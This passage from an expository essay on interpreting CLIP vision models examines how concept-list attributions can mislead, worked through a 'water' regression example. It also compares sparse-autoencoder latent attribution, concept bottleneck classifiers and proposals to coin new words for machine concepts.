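where $a$ is the amount of water in the image and $b$ is a feature without a name. Both have a variance of 1. The list contains "water" but not $b$, and someone explains the output by regressing $y$ on $a$.

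If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, the regression gives water a weight of 1, which is correct. The output has a variance of $1 + 4 = 5$, of which water explains 1, or 20%. The low figure is a sign that the explanation lacks something important.

Now suppose that $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.8 because the unnamed feature mostly occurs near water. One can then write $b = 0.8a + e$, where $e$ is the part of $b$ unrelated to water, and the output becomes

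$$y = a + 2(0.8a + e) = 2.6a + 2e.$$

The regression gives water a weight of 2.6. The variance of the output is now 8.2, and water explains $2.6^2 = 6.76$ of it, or 82%. The model uses water as before, but the explanation fits four times as well and overstates water's effect by 160%.

For any correlation $\rho$, the weight is $1 + 2\rho$ and the explained share is $(1+2\rho)^2/(5+4\rho)$. Negative correlations produce different errors.

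| Correlation | Weight for "water" (correct: 1) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.6 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 82% |

At −0.5, water seems irrelevant, and at −0.8, it seems to lower the output. The explained share at −0.8 is the same 20% as in the uncorrelated case, so the share alone can't distinguish a correct attribution from one with the wrong sign.

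The regression correctly gives water a weight of 2.6, which is the best prediction from water alone as long as new images have the same correlation. But an attribution is usually a claim about what would happen if only the water changed, and in that case one more unit of water raises the output by 1. On images where $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, predicting $2.6a$ would leave an error variance of $1.6^2 + 2^2 = 6.56$, which is worse than the 5 left by always predicting the mean.

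Adding a residual helps only if it is fitted together with the concept. Fitting water first and assigning the remainder to the residual leaves water's weight at 2.6 and gives the residual only 18% of the variance. Fitting $a$ and $b$ together gives weights of 1 and 2, even though $b$ still has no name.

SpLiCE can make the same mistake on a single image, because it depends on the angles between directions as well as on what occurs together. Suppose "water" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and the unnamed feature has the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. An image with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ then has the embedding $(2.6, 1.2)$. If the concept list contains only "water", SpLiCE gives it a weight of 2.6, ignoring normalisation and the penalty. An image with no water ($a = 0$) and $b = 2$ has the embedding $(1.6, 1.2)$ and still gets a weight of 1.6 for "water".

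### Attributing CLIP's output to latents

SAEs offer a way to calculate attributions before anyone chooses a list. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained TopK SAEs with 30,000 latents and $k = 64$ on the CLS token after the last layer of four sizes of CLIP. They then asked how much each latent contributes to the similarity $y$ between an image and a text. The contribution of latent $j$ is the change in $y$ when its value $z_j$ drops to zero. Testing every latent separately would be slow, so they estimate the change from the gradient:

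$$R_j = y - y\big|_{z_j = 0} \approx z_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}.$$

A common shortcut, the logit lens, instead measures the cosine between the text vector and the latent's atom after CLIP's final projection. It gives a latent the same score for every image, whether or not the latent is active. It also ignores the fact that CLIP compares directions, so that lengthening the image vector in one direction makes every other direction count for less. If the final normalisation has only a small offset, the gradient estimate is a positive factor times

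$$z_j\big[\cos(a_j, t) - y\,\cos(a_j, x)\big],$$

where $a_j$, $x$ and $t$ are the projected atom, the image vector and the text vector. Suppose an atom has a cosine of 0.10 with the text and 0.60 with the image, and the image's similarity to the text is 0.25. The bracket is $0.10 - 0.15 = -0.05$. The logit lens treats this latent as support for the text, although the latent slightly lowers the similarity.

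To test the scores, the researchers took 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and removed up to ten latents from each image, starting with the highest-scoring. The similarity averaged about 17% across the removals with the best scores and about 25% when they removed active latents at random. They also started with every latent at zero and restored them in order of importance. The gradient estimate recovered the similarity faster than the logit lens multiplied by activation, though the two had performed about equally well in the removal test. Activation alone was a poor guide to importance, since the most active latent in the two larger models sometimes contributed nothing or lowered the similarity.

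These tests show that the estimate predicts the effect of changing a latent at the end of CLIP. Only a normalisation and a projection come after this point, so the tests don't show how earlier layers produced the latent's value. Dreyer and colleagues note this limitation.

In one of two searches for unexpected cues, they labelled each latent with the best match among the class names of ImageNet-21k, which has many more classes than the usual 1,000. They then picked out strongly active latents that matched no name well. These responded to clip art, renderings from video games, watermarks, car logos, captions inside images and pairs of similar objects. The list was useful here because it defined the expected concepts, so latents that didn't fit it could be singled out as interesting.

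The other search looked for latents that contribute unusually much to a wrong class. For each class, the researchers calculated the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of a latent's contribution on images that really belong to the class. They then looked at images from other classes that CLIP nevertheless rated as very similar to the class name, and flagged latents for which

$$\frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} > 3.$$

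Suppose a latent for building machinery contributes 0.001 on average to the similarity between photos of crane birds and the word "crane", with a standard deviation of 0.002. If it contributes 0.021 on a photo of a building site, that is 10 standard deviations above the average, and the search flags it.

The researchers inspected the flagged latents by hand and listed 76 cases of ambiguous words, 78 of compound names such as "Egyptian cat", 21 of writing in the image and 57 of misleading correlations. Giving CLIP the full class description instead of the short name helped most with ambiguous words, where it raised the score for separating the real class from the false matches by 0.135 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It made no difference for misleading correlations.

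Their medical example shows how much such a cue can matter. They trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma from the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. Two of the most important latents responded to a red or pink tint and counted as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers doubled the red channel of the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

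They then trained another classifier on embeddings with random shifts added along the red direction, which made redness a less reliable cue. Doubling the red channel of the images now lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5 points instead of 21. That edit is drastic, but the 21-point drop confirms that the first classifier relied on redness, and the smaller drop after retraining confirms that the latent had identified roughly the right direction.

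### Would a reasonable list have contained these cues?

The answer depends on who wrote the list and what they had in mind.

| Cue | On a reasonable list? | Probable entry in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The other meaning of "crane" | Yes, as the same word | "Crane", whichever meaning applies |
| Part of a compound name | Probably, as separate words | "Egypt" or "cat" |
| Writing in the image | Only if someone thought of text | The thing the word names |
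| Clip art or watermarks | Perhaps on a list from web captions, but not on a list of objects | Missing, or a related object |
| Red tint in skin images | Yes, as a colour | "Shades of red" |

Most of these cues have ordinary names, but in several cases the list would contain the right word and still mislead. In the melanoma study, the labels for important latents include "shades of red" and "shades of pink". A dermatologist could reasonably take these to describe the lesion, but Dreyer and colleagues describe the cue as a background artefact. TCAV could also have detected the dependence on redness, but only if someone had thought to test for a tint across the whole picture.

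The examples are weaker evidence that CLIP relies on things people have no concept for, because the researchers confirmed the failure cases by hand, which favours latents that people can recognise. Of the 17,455 latents they analysed in CLIP ViT-L/14, most had top images that did not look much alike. Latents with higher activations tended to have more similar images (correlation 0.75), so latents with dissimilar images may matter less on average. But none of these tests measures the total contribution of latents that people can't recognise.

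### The case for lists

People often want to know about one particular concept. A hospital may need to know whether a classifier depends on skin tone, and an SAE dictionary without a latent for skin tone doesn't rule this out, since training with another seed might have produced one. With TCAV, the hospital can collect examples and test that concept directly. The concept also stays the same across models, whereas two SAEs may divide the same content differently.

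Claims about listed concepts are also relatively easy to check. Kim and colleagues built a dataset where they knew roughly how much a model depended on a concept, and TCAV's scores closely followed those values. Saliency maps, which mark important pixels, failed to convey the same information to people. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the concepts for glasses from SpLiCE's representations of celebrity photos, CLIP's accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while its accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

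Labels also help find concepts that an SAE spreads over many latents. Klotz and colleagues found that supervised probes did better on known attributes than small groups of latents did.

Lists can also serve as a check on SAEs. Rocchi and colleagues treat the concept directions of a bottleneck model as a partial reference and ask whether a few atoms can rebuild them. If $v$ is the direction for a listed concept, they look for non-negative weights $\alpha_i$ such that

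$$v \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\,a_i,$$

with most of the weights equal to zero. All the vectors that a dictionary can build with non-negative weights form what they call its concept cone. In their view, list-based methods and SAEs both choose such a cone and differ mainly in how they choose it.

The requirement to use only a few atoms is essential. In two dimensions, three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can build every vector with nonnegative weights, and in 768 dimensions 769 suitable atoms are enough. So a dictionary with tens of thousands of atoms could contain every listed concept in its cone without having learned anything about them. Rocchi and colleagues therefore combine several measures, and they report that moderate sparsity gives the best match with listed concepts. They don't expect a full match, since an SAE should also find things that aren't on the list.

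### Discovering first and naming later

Rao and colleagues criticise bottleneck models for fixing the concepts in advance, because the image encoder may not be able to detect them. A language model's description of a class, for example, may include properties that aren't visible. Rao and colleagues instead start from an SAE's latents and name them with the nearest-word method. They then freeze the SAE and train a linear classifier on its latents. An L1 penalty on the classifier's weights keeps the number of latents per class small.

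The table gives their accuracy results for CLIP ViT-B/16. LF-CBM, LaBo and CDM are bottleneck models that use concept lists suited to each task. The linear probe uses the original embedding without concepts.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| LF-CBM | 75.4% | 50.6% | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| LaBo | 78.9% | – | 95.7% | 81.2% |
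| CDM | 79.3% | 52.6% | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| Named SAE latents | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |

Although the SAE was trained on a separate set of captioned web images, its latents did better than the lists on all four datasets and nearly as well as the probe. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, however, LaBo was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The discovered latents keep most of the information a classifier needs.

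But the table provides no evidence about the names. The classifier uses only the activation values, so shuffling the names would not change its accuracy.

Rao and colleagues came closer to testing what the latents mean by using a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which every landbird in the training set appears on land and every waterbird on water. They trained a classifier with only five concepts per class, then either kept only the bird-related concepts or removed them.

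| Concepts in use | Overall accuracy | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| Only bird-related | 89.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| None bird-related | 60.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% |

Accuracy on landbirds on land and waterbirds on water changed much less. Without the bird-related concepts, the classifier still recognised 95% of landbirds on land but fewer than a third of the birds on the unusual background. One would expect this if the remaining concepts described backgrounds, so the division into bird and background concepts must be roughly right.

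Methods that discover features first still use a concept list to name them, so the vocabulary limits what a latent can be called. Some of the resulting explanations are odd. A photo of a junkyard got the concept "toaster", apparently because of a corroded surface, and a reader could easily believe that the classifier had found a toaster there. Glaciers got "alps" and "everest". The method also explains a newly trained classifier and, as Dreyer and colleagues point out, no longer explains CLIP's own predictions.

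Later work addresses some of these problems. Dreyer and colleagues attribute CLIP's own output to latents, so the explanation doesn't depend on a new classifier. Qin and colleagues built the sparse code into CLIP itself, which makes the latents part of the model. Zaigrajew and colleagues made naming stricter, but then only a few per cent of the latents kept a name. Anyone who builds a classifier on latents must therefore either keep the unnamed ones, so that people can't read all of its explanations, or drop them, which makes it another list-based method and loses whatever information they carried.

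### New words for features without names

A third option is to give such features new names. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that some concepts belong only to people, that others belong only to machines, and that even those that seem shared probably differ in detail. They therefore propose neologisms, new words that people can use to refer to a machine's concepts and to teach machines human ones.

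They argue that familiar names encourage confirmation bias. Researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Writing $\text{sentiment}_M$ instead, with M for machine, would remind readers that what the unit tracks may differ from what we mean by sentiment. Similarly, $\text{water}_M$ would be a safer name for a latent that fires on most water and some polished floors.

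They also accept that people may be able to describe anything with a long enough phrase, but argue that long descriptions are awkward to use. Without a word for "house", for example, someone would struggle to talk about a houseboat. In response to the view that larger models will come to share our concepts, they argue that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to develop more concepts that we lack.

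Hewitt and colleagues' best example comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that people can learn at least some machine concepts, although these learners were among the best players in the world. In their own demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to language models for properties such as the length of a response, and trained only the vectors for these words. They have no comparable result for vision.

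Vision researchers already coin names for features occasionally, such as Fel and colleagues' "Elsewhere", which makes it easier to ask whether other models have such latents too. But as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, being able to refer to something isn't the same as understanding it. A new word would be worth keeping if people who had learned it from a few images could find the feature in new ones, much as participants did in Colin and colleagues' location task. It would also make sense to coin words only for latents that recur across seeds.

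### What a list-based explanation should state

Concept lists are still better for answering specific questions, and the water example suggests how to make the resulting explanations more trustworthy. Researchers should report how much an explanation leaves unexplained, how it changes when they add unnamed latents, and how much it depends on the list.

The unexplained share should be measured on the output being explained, because it can differ between outputs. SpLiCE's reconstructions, for example, kept most of CLIP's accuracy but fitted the embeddings poorly. Repeating the calculation with random vectors in place of the concepts also helps, because a long list can fit well by chance. TCAV has no such share, but one could calculate how much of the gradient lies in the space spanned by the concept vectors. In the example, the gradient of $a + 2b$ is $(1, 2)$ and the correct vector for water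 is $(1, 0)$, which covers $1/5 = 20\%$ of the gradient's squared length. Fifty random directions in 768 dimensions would cover about 6.5% on average, so a list of fifty concepts should cover clearly more.

An attribution can be wrong even when the unexplained share is small, as the 82% in the example shows. One should therefore refit the model with the most important unnamed latents added to the listed concepts. If the weight of "water" falls from 2.6 to 1, some of its original weight belonged to another feature, and one can discover this without naming that feature. If the weight hardly changes, the attribution is more credible, although the SAE may have missed the other feature. Including the SAE's reconstruction error in the fit would partly cover that case. Where possible, one should also edit the images so that only the water changes.

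Comparing results from several lists is an easy way to measure the effect of the list. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced their vocabulary with one generated by a language model, both the accuracy and the fit of the reconstructions became significantly worse. Another simple test is to remove one concept at a time. If removing "water" moves its weight to "boat", there is also reason to doubt "boat" in explanations where it appears by itself.
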